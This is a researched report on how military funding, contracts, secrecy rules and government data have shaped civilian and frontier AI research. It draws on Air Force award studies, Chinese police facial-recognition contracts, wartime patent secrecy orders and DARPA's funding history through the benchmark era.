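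The table shows how much winning changed a company's chance of each outcome, in percentage points. An "original" patent draws on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields.

| Later outcome | Open award | Conventional award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military contract outside the program | +11.4 | −8.6 (not significant) |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 | No clear effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative (weakly significant) |
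| An original patent | +7 | No clear effect |
| Repeat awards from the same program | No clear effect | Positive (weakly significant) |

About one company in six later got a military contract outside the program, so an increase of 11.4 percentage points is large, although the margin of error is wide. Open awards had these effects and cost a third as much as conventional ones. Winning a conventional award mostly made a company more likely to win more conventional awards, which officials regard as a failure because the program is supposed to lead to work outside it. Conventional awards had no measurable benefits between 2003 and 2016 either, before the open competitions began, so their weak results can't be explained simply by open competitions drawing away the good projects.

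The open competitions attracted different companies. Almost 10 percent of the applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2 percent in the conventional competitions, and more of them were in places like Silicon Valley. Such companies might benefit more from any award, so Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Winning the open award still raised their chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an original patent by 10.7 points. Conventional competitions with looser topics also led to more patents. The effect of winning on venture capital was no longer statistically significant for the 507 companies after adjusting for their age, size and technology, so it probably depends more than the other effects on who applies.

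Howell and colleagues think open awards work because a startup can show investors that a very large customer wants something the startup was already developing for civilian buyers. Anduril got its first US government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023.

Anduril makes military products, so not all of this investment should count as a gain for civilian research. The venture capital figure could also overstate the national gain. If an investor backs the narrow winner instead of the narrow loser, the gap between the two companies widens but total investment stays the same.

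The result is even harder to apply to frontier developers because half the companies in the sample had five employees or fewer. Investors in a company that small learn from a $50,000 award that its technology is useful, but OpenAI's investors knew that its models were useful without a Pentagon award.

### Research in the hope of a later sale

A small research award is valuable partly because it may lead to a much larger order. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) uses "guaranteed demand" to mean an implicit promise that the company with the best research will get the purchase contract without further competition. A grant carries no such promise. When NASA chose SpaceX as the only developer of its moon lander in 2021, Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs for a chance to keep competing.

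Suppose a purchase contract would bring a company $20 million in profit. By spending $1 million of its own on research, the company can raise its chance of winning the research competition from 40 to 50 percent. If the winner automatically gets the purchase contract, the added research is worth 10 percent of $20 million, or $2 million, so the company spends the money. Now suppose the government reopens the bidding, and winning the research competition raises the chance of a sale by only 25 percentage points. The added research is then worth $500,000, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't do it.

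Belenzon and Cioaca matched $5.9 trillion of federal contracts, military and civilian, to publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015. The contractors received an average of $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in purchases. To separate cause from correlation, they predicted each company's research contracts from changes in government buying that had little to do with that company, including windfalls in agency budgets. They found that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $4.7 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3 percent more papers, and it employed 10 percent more renowned scientists, but its patents did not increase.

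Those 47 cents per dollar are not far from the 64 cents that Moretti and colleagues calculated for American aerospace. The patent result is the opposite of the Air Force result, perhaps because large listed companies and five-person startups want different things from the government. Belenzon and Cioaca argue that guaranteed demand matters most for research that is hard to profit from in private markets, such as work that rivals can easily copy. They have to infer the promise of a purchase from such patterns, because contracts do not state it and federal records do not link research contracts to later purchases.

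They also find that the effect weakened over time. Reforms in the 1980s and 1990s pushed agencies to buy more commercial products and hold more open bidding, so the company doing the research was less certain to get the sale.

Guaranteed military demand adds little incentive for frontier AI research because developers already have strong commercial reasons to do it. The Pentagon has not promised much demand either. Its 2025 agreements are two-year prototype deals of the "other transaction" type, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. American law allows officials to follow a successful, competitively awarded prototype deal with a production contract without new bidding. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September 2026 that relying on one model had been a mistake and that getting several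 was the top priority, as Vincent reported. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. A developer that could lose the work so quickly has less reason to pay for research that only the military would use.

### Police data and commercial software in China

A contract can also provide data that a company could not buy. The closest direct evidence on AI comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which studies Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. Police forces hire these companies to analyze surveillance video, which gives the companies far more footage of faces than they could collect themselves.

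The economists start from a simple model of a company with government and commercial customers. In slightly simplified form:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, commercial staff)

government software = G(government data, private data, shared tools, government staff)

A company can use the same government data for both police and commercial products. It might train a model to track a face across street cameras, then adapt the model to track shoppers in a store. But an engineer can work on only one product at a time. A police contract therefore increases commercial output if the data and tools add more than the company loses by moving engineers to police work.

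Beraja and colleagues could not see how much data each company received, so they instead measured how many high-resolution cameras per resident local authorities had bought before the contract. More cameras per resident means more recordings of the same face from different angles, which are especially useful for training. They call a contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

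They then made a triple comparison, first measuring how many more products each company released after its first police contract than before it. Next, they compared companies that won their contracts at different times to remove the effect of industry-wide growth. Finally, they subtracted the increase after data-scarce contracts from the increase after data-rich ones. The table shows additional products three years after the contract, calculated from their estimates.

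| Intended customer | After a data-scarce contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The differences are 20.2 percent more commercial software and 51.9 percent more government software, relative to the companies' earlier output. The 95 percent interval for the commercial difference is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Only these differences are evidence about the effect of data. The rest of the increase could come from the money or reputation that any police contract brings, or from companies winning contracts when they were about to grow anyway.

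Companies with data-rich contracts did better, and their advantage changed little after adjusting for their age, capital and earlier output, or for the contract's size and tasks and the wealth of the area. They were older and had more capital, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract. They also released more software for storing and transmitting data, a sign that they had learned to handle large datasets. Beraja and colleagues find that this learning does not explain most of the commercial gain, so they attribute an important part of it to the data and the models trained on it.

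The study's method of sorting products by customer is weaker. Its neural network was right only about 72 percent of the time on test examples. Since government software increased more than commercial software, some of the apparent commercial gain could be mislabeled government products. This is less likely because the result stayed the same when the analysis included only products that the network classified with more confidence. The study also counted product releases, which shows less about how good the software was or how well it sold.

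The buyers were police forces and other domestic security agencies, not armed forces, and the models were narrow facial recognition models. The study is good evidence that government data can help commercial AI if companies are allowed to reuse the data, or at least the models they train on it.

### Whether frontier developers can train on military data

Developers of the most widely used military chatbots have promised not to train their public models on government data from those chatbots. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) states that data from the Pentagon's AI portal stays within the government's systems and that OpenAI does not use it to train or improve its public or commercial models. Google Cloud (2025) made a similar promise about Google's public models. The Pentagon has good reason to insist on this, since a public model trained on military documents might reveal their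 contents to anyone who asked the right questions.

The Pentagon may eventually allow some training on classified systems, but in a form that keeps the benefit within the military. In March 2026, The Decoder, an AI news site, summarized an MIT Technology Review report on plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data. Up to that point, models had been able to read a classified document to answer a question, but not to learn from it permanently. The training would take place in accredited data centers, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

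Under this plan, commercial products could not use the data or, presumably, the trained copy. In the model of Beraja and colleagues, the equation for commercial software would no longer include government data, but the engineers who trained the military copy would still be unavailable for other work. The effect found in China could then reverse.

Even if frontier developers could use military data freely, they would probably gain less from it than the Chinese companies did from police video. About three million people have access to the Pentagon's portal, where they mostly do office work. That number is equal to less than half a percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The military has some data with no civilian equivalent, such as sensor recordings from combat, but these seem unlikely to help a model write software or do AI research. Maintenance records for aircraft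 engines might be more useful, because airlines have similar problems.

### What classified work returns to the commercial product

Developers can still learn from military work without keeping the data. According to Biddle, all four 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, with companies receiving material including benchmark datasets and mission briefings. If a military test showed that a model loses track of a supply plan with 500 steps, the developer could not keep the plan, but it could write similar exercises about a grocery chain and train its next commercial model on them. This is similar to the shared tools in the Chinese study. Nobody has measured how often developers do this.

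Some of the work is on military versions of models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was not the final version and deny agreeing to part of it. The government blacked out the same section of the version signed in February 2026, so it is unclear whether the refinement improves a model that commercial customers also use or only the military's copy.

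For ordinary office work, improvements clearly flow slowly from the commercial product to the military one. The models on the Pentagon's portal are modified versions of public ones, and approval for secret data is much harder to get, as Breaking Defense reported in February 2026. OpenAI began work that month on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified information. In June the company expected to launch it in early July, but it arrived at the end of August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer took four hours on government systems, partly because the portal did not connect to other software. Users who get a model months late, with fewer features, are unlikely to discover much that commercial customers have not already found.

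Security work may be more useful to civilians. Fortune (2026) points out that law firms, drug companies and banks, like the military, want AI to use their confidential files without exposing them. A developer that learns to keep one intelligence unit's files separate from another's could sell the same protection to a bank. That would bring in revenue and help more companies adopt AI, though it would not by itself make the models more capable.

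### Open or specified

The 2025 agreements look more like the Air Force's open competitions than its conventional ones, which request a specific product. The CDAO announcement described the work only as developing AI agents for a range of missions. According to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts to Develop National Security Prototypes*, Anthropic was to identify where AI could help most and then build prototypes using Pentagon data.

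The classified-network agreements of May 2026 are closer to procurement. The Pentagon chose from existing products and set the security requirements they had to meet. Oracle was the eighth company to join, according to Breaking Defense.

Open terms are probably better for the pace of frontier AI than narrow specifications, because a developer can propose work that also helps its main product. But they make it easier to charge the Pentagon for work the developer had already planned. Howell and colleagues can rule out that Air Force awards paid only for such work at small companies near the cutoff, because companies that just missed it patented less than those that just made it. There is no similar group of losing frontier developers, because the Pentagon gave agreements to most of the leading American ones.

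### Why commercial companies stay away

A contract has no direct effect on a company that never bids for it. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI companies (111 of them, judging by the percentages) about working with the Pentagon. Only 3.6 percent agreed, even slightly, that barriers to entering the defense market were low. About 88 percent agreed that competing for a Pentagon contract was slower and harder than competing for a commercial one, and 79 percent agreed that carrying out a Pentagon contract cost more.

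Nearly three quarters of the respondents said contributing to national security was very or extremely important when choosing a customer. Larger shares said the same of the timing of awards and funding (86 percent), freedom to revise the product during the contract (84 percent) and the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights (83 percent).

Traditional Pentagon contracts often make all three difficult because they begin with a fixed list of requirements and use standard clauses. Intellectual property is especially awkward for AI because the Pentagon's standard rules on data rights depend on when a company developed its software, but a model changes each time the company retrains it. Bowne recommends other transaction agreements, which start from a problem instead of a specification and let the parties negotiate who owns the result. Bowne is a US military lawyer, and the survey measures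 opinions, not how many companies turned down contracts. The survey also dates from before most of these companies were selling large language models.

Many of the costs are the same whether a contract is large or small. If security approval and special accounting cost $1 million, a startup hoping for $500,000 of military sales will stay away, while a company expecting $50 million can easily cover the expense. This favors large contractors and the intermediaries that adapt other companies' models for government use. Companies that stay away miss the revenue and any useful lessons, but they keep their engineers on civilian projects. The barriers therefore limit both the help and the harm that military funding brings to civilian AI.

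A company considering its first military contract now has to allow for the chance that a dispute with the Pentagon will drive away civilian customers too. After Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on terms of use, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge overturned one designation in August 2026, according to The Intercept, and the other was still before an appeals court in September.

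## Secrecy and the spread of knowledge

A company that takes a military contract may not be allowed to share what it learns, or even to use it in its own civilian products. Suppose an engineer on a drone project discovers how to run a vision model with a tenth of the usual memory. In an open field, the engineer would publish the method, and within a few years phones and portable medical scanners might use it. Government secrecy can prevent this at several points.

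Classification covers information that the government owns, pays for or controls. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may read it, so a company may have to keep a classified method from its own civilian engineers. A patent secrecy order can also cover an invention that a company made with its own money. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and the application (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not disclose the invention while the order is in force, which usually rules out selling any product that would reveal it.

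Export rules leave the domestic market open but can require a license to send technology abroad. Describing the technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can also count as an export. The rules for civilian and dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses) generally exempt published information, so they mainly affect what a company doesn't publish. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

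An engineer who leaves classified work to join a phone maker will still be good at reducing memory use, but is not allowed to share the classified method, even decades later.

### Patents under wartime secrecy orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) uses the Second World War to measure the harm done by such restrictions. In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order inventions into secrecy. Any one of four agencies could secure an order by recommending it, but all four had to agree to lift it early. Inventors could not appeal, and soon faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. More than 60 percent of the patents in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were secret in each field's peak year. On November 30, 1945, the government lifted almost all the orders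 at once.

A simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross avoids this problem by using filing dates. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 could stay secret for only a few months. If longer secrecy does harm, secret patents filed in 1940 should do worse relative to open patents from the same year than secret patents filed in 1945 do.

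Gross found 8,475 of the orders in archives and left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after the war. The data also include 13,131 patents that officials reviewed but left open. These patents should show the same pattern over time if the results were due to whatever drew officials' attention to the inventions, but they don't.

The effect on later inventors depended on who held the patent. Among patents held by companies outside the wartime research program, secret ones from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open ones to receive any citation by 1979. Secret ones from 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely to be cited, presumably because they were better inventions and the secrecy was too short to matter. The difference, about 13 points, is the estimated reduction in the chance of citation from the longer secrecy.

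The gap was mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Other inventors therefore seem to have built on the ideas late rather than never. Longer secrecy also did not clearly reduce the number of patents that became highly cited. The patent office did not print citations before February 1947, which hides some early follow-on work, but Gross finds much the same pattern by tracing the spread of new technical words from patent titles.

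Companies with contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency, show no detectable loss of citations, and neither does the full sample of contractors and non-contractors. Part of the reason may be that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers.

Some companies left the affected fields. The table compares a company whose wartime patents in a field were all secret with one that had hardly any secret patents there. It shows the percentage-point difference in their chance of patenting in that field after the war, relative to the early 1930s.

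| Companies | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With a wartime research contract | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The companies with the highest shares of secret patents account for most of the drop in patenting, so a single secrecy order probably had little effect. Gross thinks companies did less research in these fields, rather than continuing to invent without filing for patents, because large firms would be more likely to switch to trade secrets but small firms cut their patenting most.

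Secrecy kept products off the market too. Gross searched five catalogs from Du Pont, then the largest American chemical maker, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. In 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared, compared with about 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. By 1949 there was no clear difference. The catalogs cover only one company, and customers may have found substitutes elsewhere, so the loss to buyers is unknown.

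Despite these costs, the orders seem to have done what Congress wanted. In a summary for VoxEU, Gross gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples of words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Before 1945, such words were no more common in books than other new technical words. Their use jumped when the orders ended, while the use of words from patents that officials had reviewed and left open did not. This is good evidence that little about the secret inventions reached print, but weaker evidence that the patent orders themselves worked, because the military was also classifying its own work and word counts in books can't detect espionage.

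It is also unclear whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and Gross has no clean comparison to show how they would have grown without the orders.

### How much of AI research is still open

The patent office now uses this power much less. From 2005 to 2015 it issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. But agencies renew many old orders every year, and 5,784 were in force at the end of fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Of that year's 132 new orders, 39 covered private inventions in which the government had no property interest. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* said that 6,543 orders were in force and 18 new ones were issued for such inventions in fiscal 2025.

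Frontier developers mostly protect their training methods as trade secrets, so a patent secrecy order would rarely hide a method that rivals could otherwise have learned. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety.

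Developers hold back some models as well. According to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Anthropic first released Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. Companies also use new models internally before anyone outside has access.

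Military secrecy deprives other firms only of knowledge they would otherwise have gained. If a developer would have kept a training method secret for two years anyway, classifying it for five delays rivals by at most three more years. The added delay is shorter if rivals discover the method themselves before it is declassified.

By 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so the secrecy delayed open research by about four years. Frontier AI developers might rediscover a hidden method faster than that, because several of them work on similar problems with similar equipment. But even a one-year delay is long in frontier AI.

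The loss from secrecy could be larger in robotics and computer vision, where researchers still publish a great deal. Both are also closer to what the Pentagon's drone budget would pay for. Secrecy in these fields may hold back civilian drones or warehouse robots even if it has little effect on the next general-purpose model. Such slow spillovers may be one reason researchers struggle to find a lasting productivity gain from defense research.

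The wartime results also give more reason to worry about small firms than about frontier developers. Most of the leading American developers are large and have military agreements, and Gross found no clear harm to large companies or to wartime contractors. A startup or university group without a government customer is more like the companies that were harmed.

### Classified copies and cleared staff

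When a developer puts a language model on a classified network, it installs a copy and civilians can go on using the original, whereas a wartime secrecy order kept the invention itself from civilians. In early 2026 Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for government, was the only language model on classified networks, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts but were not ready, according to the same post. Agreements in May 2026 also brought in Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and the startup Reflection, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

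Secrecy covers what the military does with its copy of a model. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters in September that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, as Vincent reported. A civilian developer can learn very little from that without knowing which tasks the users had in mind.

The barrier would be higher if the Pentagon carried out its plan to let companies train models on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would become part of the model, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, and nobody can reliably separate such secrets from any general skill the model gained. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images, and companies could more easily reuse what they learned from those tests.

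Knowledge from military work probably spreads mainly through staff, who can reuse general lessons without repeating anything secret. OpenAI promised in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, with cleared safety researchers also involved. The company did not explain in the announcement which lessons these people may apply to its civilian models.

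Some knowledge may spread only among the leading companies. OpenAI expects to join a Pentagon working group where frontier developers and cloud companies will discuss emerging capabilities. Under the 2025 contracts, developers were also to brief the Pentagon on the risks of their unreleased models, according to Biddle. Startups, universities and independent safety researchers outside these meetings do not get this information.

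### Early access for the government

The government has also asked to see models before most customers do. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, with protections for intellectual property. The director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models qualify, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Officials set the threshold using classified tests of cyber capabilities. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

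In practice the arrangement may be less voluntary. CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use new models. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

The White House finalized the details of the testing framework in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that this secrecy favored the large companies, which had read the rules, over open-source developers, who had largely missed the preview. Gross raises the possibility that invention secrecy also favors established firms. Such a firm can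 no longer see its rivals' work, but they can't see its work either, and it can keep earning money from its older inventions.

These requests come without money, so they are not an effect of military AI funding, though a company that hopes for military contracts has one more reason to agree to them.

### Slower rivals and a slower leader

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and secrecy around a military project stretches the lead to nine months. The rival has slowed down, and customers may pay higher prices for longer, but the most capable model still arrives on the same date. The patent data offer slight evidence of this. Long secrecy made other companies less likely to build on an invention, but Gross found no such effect on how often companies cited their own secret patents.

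Secrecy can also slow the leading developers. They read other groups' papers and hire each other's staff, so each would learn less if more of the field's best work became classified. Clearance rules can also keep teams within a company from sharing their work. If the people who solved a problem on a classified network can't share the solution with the team training the next civilian model, that team may have to solve it again. This is more likely at a company with many foreign researchers, who generally can't get clearances.

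A limit on sales works more slowly. A developer that is allowed to sell its best model to only a few customers earns less and has less to spend on computing for the next one. A 30-day government preview should do much less harm, because the developer can keep using the model for its own research during the wait and schedule the preview alongside tests it would have run anyway.

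## How military funding steers AI research

Military funding affects which research people do. Economists study such choices under the name "directed technical change." In Daron Acemoglu's models from around 2000, companies prefer inventions that would sell in a larger market or cost less to develop. A large buyer can therefore change what people invent even if the total amount of research stays the same.

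Suppose a company divides 100 researchers between language software and drone vision. Its profit from each field is proportional to the size of the market and to the square root of the number of researchers, since each added researcher contributes less than the one before. The most profitable split is then

researchers on language / researchers on drones = (language market / drone market)²

If the language market is worth $3 billion and the drone market $1 billion, the company puts 90 people on language and 10 on drones. If a defense ministry then orders another $1 billion of drone software, the best split becomes 69 and 31. If the ministry orders $1 billion of language software instead, the best split becomes 94 and 6. The drone order moves 21 people because it doubles a small market, while the language order moves four because it adds a third to a large one.

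The real response depends on how quickly returns fall. It seems strong in medicine, where Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that a 1 percent larger market for a type of drug led to roughly 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type.

A funder can also make one area of research cheaper by supplying equipment, training or data, as Chinese police did by providing video for facial recognition. This effect can outlast the funding, because trained people and working tools make the next project in that area cheaper.

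### The perceptron and its better-funded rival

Private organizations, not the military, supported the earliest AI research. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, this work depended on Bell Laboratories and IBM. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field.

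The military was quick to fund AI research. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize patterns by adjusting the connections between artificial neurons. The Office of Naval Research and an Air Force research center sponsored the Mark I version, which Rosenblatt's team first showed to the public in June 1960, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory*. By September 1961 the Navy had awarded contracts worth $153,000. The CIA studied whether the machine could find planes and ships in aerial photographs. But the research was not secret, and *Final Summary Report on Contract NONR 401-40 Cognitive Systems Research Program* (Rosenblatt, 1971), written for the Navy, was unclassified and available to anyone.

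Modern language models also learn by adjusting connections, though their training methods were developed later. Someone would probably have built a machine like the perceptron without Navy funding, perhaps a few years later. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described artificial neurons in 1943, and Marvin Minsky had written a doctoral thesis on neural networks in 1954.

The military also paid for the main rival approach, symbolic AI, in which a program follows explicit rules of logic. The Air Force funded Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved mathematical theorems. Many regard it as the first successful AI program. By the mid-1960s J.C.R. Licklider, who had led DARPA's computing office, openly criticized perceptrons and strongly favored the symbolic approach. DARPA's awards could reach millions of dollars, far more than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. So the largest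 military funder pushed AI away from the approach behind today's frontier models. It is unclear how much this delayed neural networks, because simple perceptrons had mathematical limits and the computers of the 1960s were far too slow to train large networks.

### Flexible money for a few laboratories

DARPA opened its computing office in 1962 and soon concentrated its AI money on MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a program on shared computers, went to AI with few specific objectives. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the agency reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It awarded this money without competitive review and did not require results.

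Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI would help officers command their forces, but the money went to work on language, vision, theorem proving and graphics. Haigh calls the field's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own interests. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Haigh cites, argued instead that military concerns with command and control shaped even Licklider's idea of interactive computing.

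Civilian benefits followed, often unexpectedly. John McCarthy developed the programming language LISP at MIT in the late 1950s, with help from IBM and a military-funded laboratory. LISP's methods for managing computer memory automatically influenced later languages such as Java. Military-funded laboratories also trained many of the people who took AI to other universities and into companies.

Much less early AI research would have happened without Pentagon funding. Around 1960, an internal IBM report argued against broad support for AI, and the National Science Foundation made few grants for computing research. This is the episode in AI's history where military funding most plausibly sped up the whole field.

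### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

For fiscal 1970, the Pentagon asked for $311 million for basic research of the kind universities do, while the National Science Foundation asked for $277 million. Senator Mike Mansfield thought scientists should not depend so heavily on the military. In 1969 Congress passed his amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function.

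Officials went further than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported in 1970 that they had applied the test to some projects that still had money from earlier years. The House had already voted to drop the restriction for the next year, but the pressure for military relevance continued. According to *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* by Science for the People, an organization critical of military research, for a time such research either left universities or became more openly military.

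The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for the three main AI laboratories hardly fell, but that the agency began to demand interim reports and tangible results. After a skeptical British review of AI in 1973 and a similar American one, DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot Shakey had led to lasting work on planning and machine vision.

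DARPA also cut funding for speech recognition. In 1971 it began spending $3 million a year to develop programs that could understand continuous speech, and it planned a second five-year phase. One of Carnegie Mellon's systems came close to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. DARPA canceled the second phase. IBM kept working on the problem, so research would probably have continued without the military, though more slowly. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method for recognizing speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems. The company won DARPA contracts and in 1997 released dictation software for ordinary computers.

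DARPA's new demands seem to have changed what the leading laboratories did more than they reduced AI research overall. Popular histories often describe the mid-1970s as an "AI winter", but Haigh disputes this in the Communications of the ACM column, noting that membership of the main American AI society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest more than research, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

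### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to improve machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), along with the computers that ran them. Three military projects were supposed to show the results: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60 percent of the money went to industry.

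The table shows federal funding for AI research, in millions of dollars, calculated from figures in the National Research Council's history.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing (all budgeted as applied) | 49.0 | 115.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274.0 |
| Applied share of total | 58% | 69% |

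Strategic Computing did not grow at the expense of basic research, since funding for basic research nearly doubled, but funding for applied research grew faster. The categories are somewhat arbitrary, but researchers also noticed the change in how DARPA funded their work.

The program attracted a great deal of private investment, much of it in expert systems and in expensive computers built to run LISP. Then cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems destroyed the market for LISP computers, and contractors struggled to meet the military projects' milestones. One difficulty was that machines needed massive amounts of common-sense knowledge, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). The book follows the program to 1993.

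Some of the boom would have happened anyway. Companies were already using expert systems before 1983, and Japan had announced its own large advanced computing program. DARPA probably made the boom bigger and tied it more closely to particular machines. When those machines failed, private investors shared the losses. The program's more lasting contribution was in speech research, where DARPA tried a new way of judging results.

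### Shared benchmarks

In the mid-1980s a DARPA program manager, Charles Wayne, persuaded the agency to fund speech and language research on a large scale again. Every group would work on the same task with the same data, and a neutral government agency would score the results by a measure fixed in advance. Researchers call this the common task framework. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes one task in which programs had to answer spoken questions about airline flights. DARPA was paying ten groups for speech research, and AT&T took part in the tests without DARPA funding.

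Some researchers complained that the twice-yearly tests were like being back in first grade. But the tests let them see which methods worked, and groups that had objected began testing their own systems every hour. Successful techniques spread quickly, often into products.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with making this practice the norm and helping AI move from explicit rules to machine learning. DARPA paid for results on a test, and statistical methods did better, so it did not need to order anyone to use them. *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)* (1996) suggested that the link between scores and funding had made American researchers willing to use any method that worked, even if theory favored another.

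Private companies were also moving in this direction. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM, which also supplied data. The European Commission rejected such competitions after looking at the cost, which suggests the practice would have spread more slowly without DARPA. The comparison is rough, because European groups could also enter the American tests.

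The effect on frontier AI may have been large but indirect. In 2012 a neural network won a competition based on ImageNet, an academic collection of labeled photographs, by a wide margin. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. ImageNet was not a military project, but by then researchers were used to settling disagreements by comparing results on a shared test.

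Pressure to show measurable progress may also have held neural networks back earlier. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. Senior researchers remembered DARPA's early funding as "patient money" and said that Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, wanted to see metrics every year. Some blamed this pressure for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011, because the networks did not score well immediately. Others thought benchmarks had helped the field drop elegant methods that did not work. These accounts rely on memory, and the neglect may also be explained by a lack of data and computing power, since both were far scarcer in 1995.

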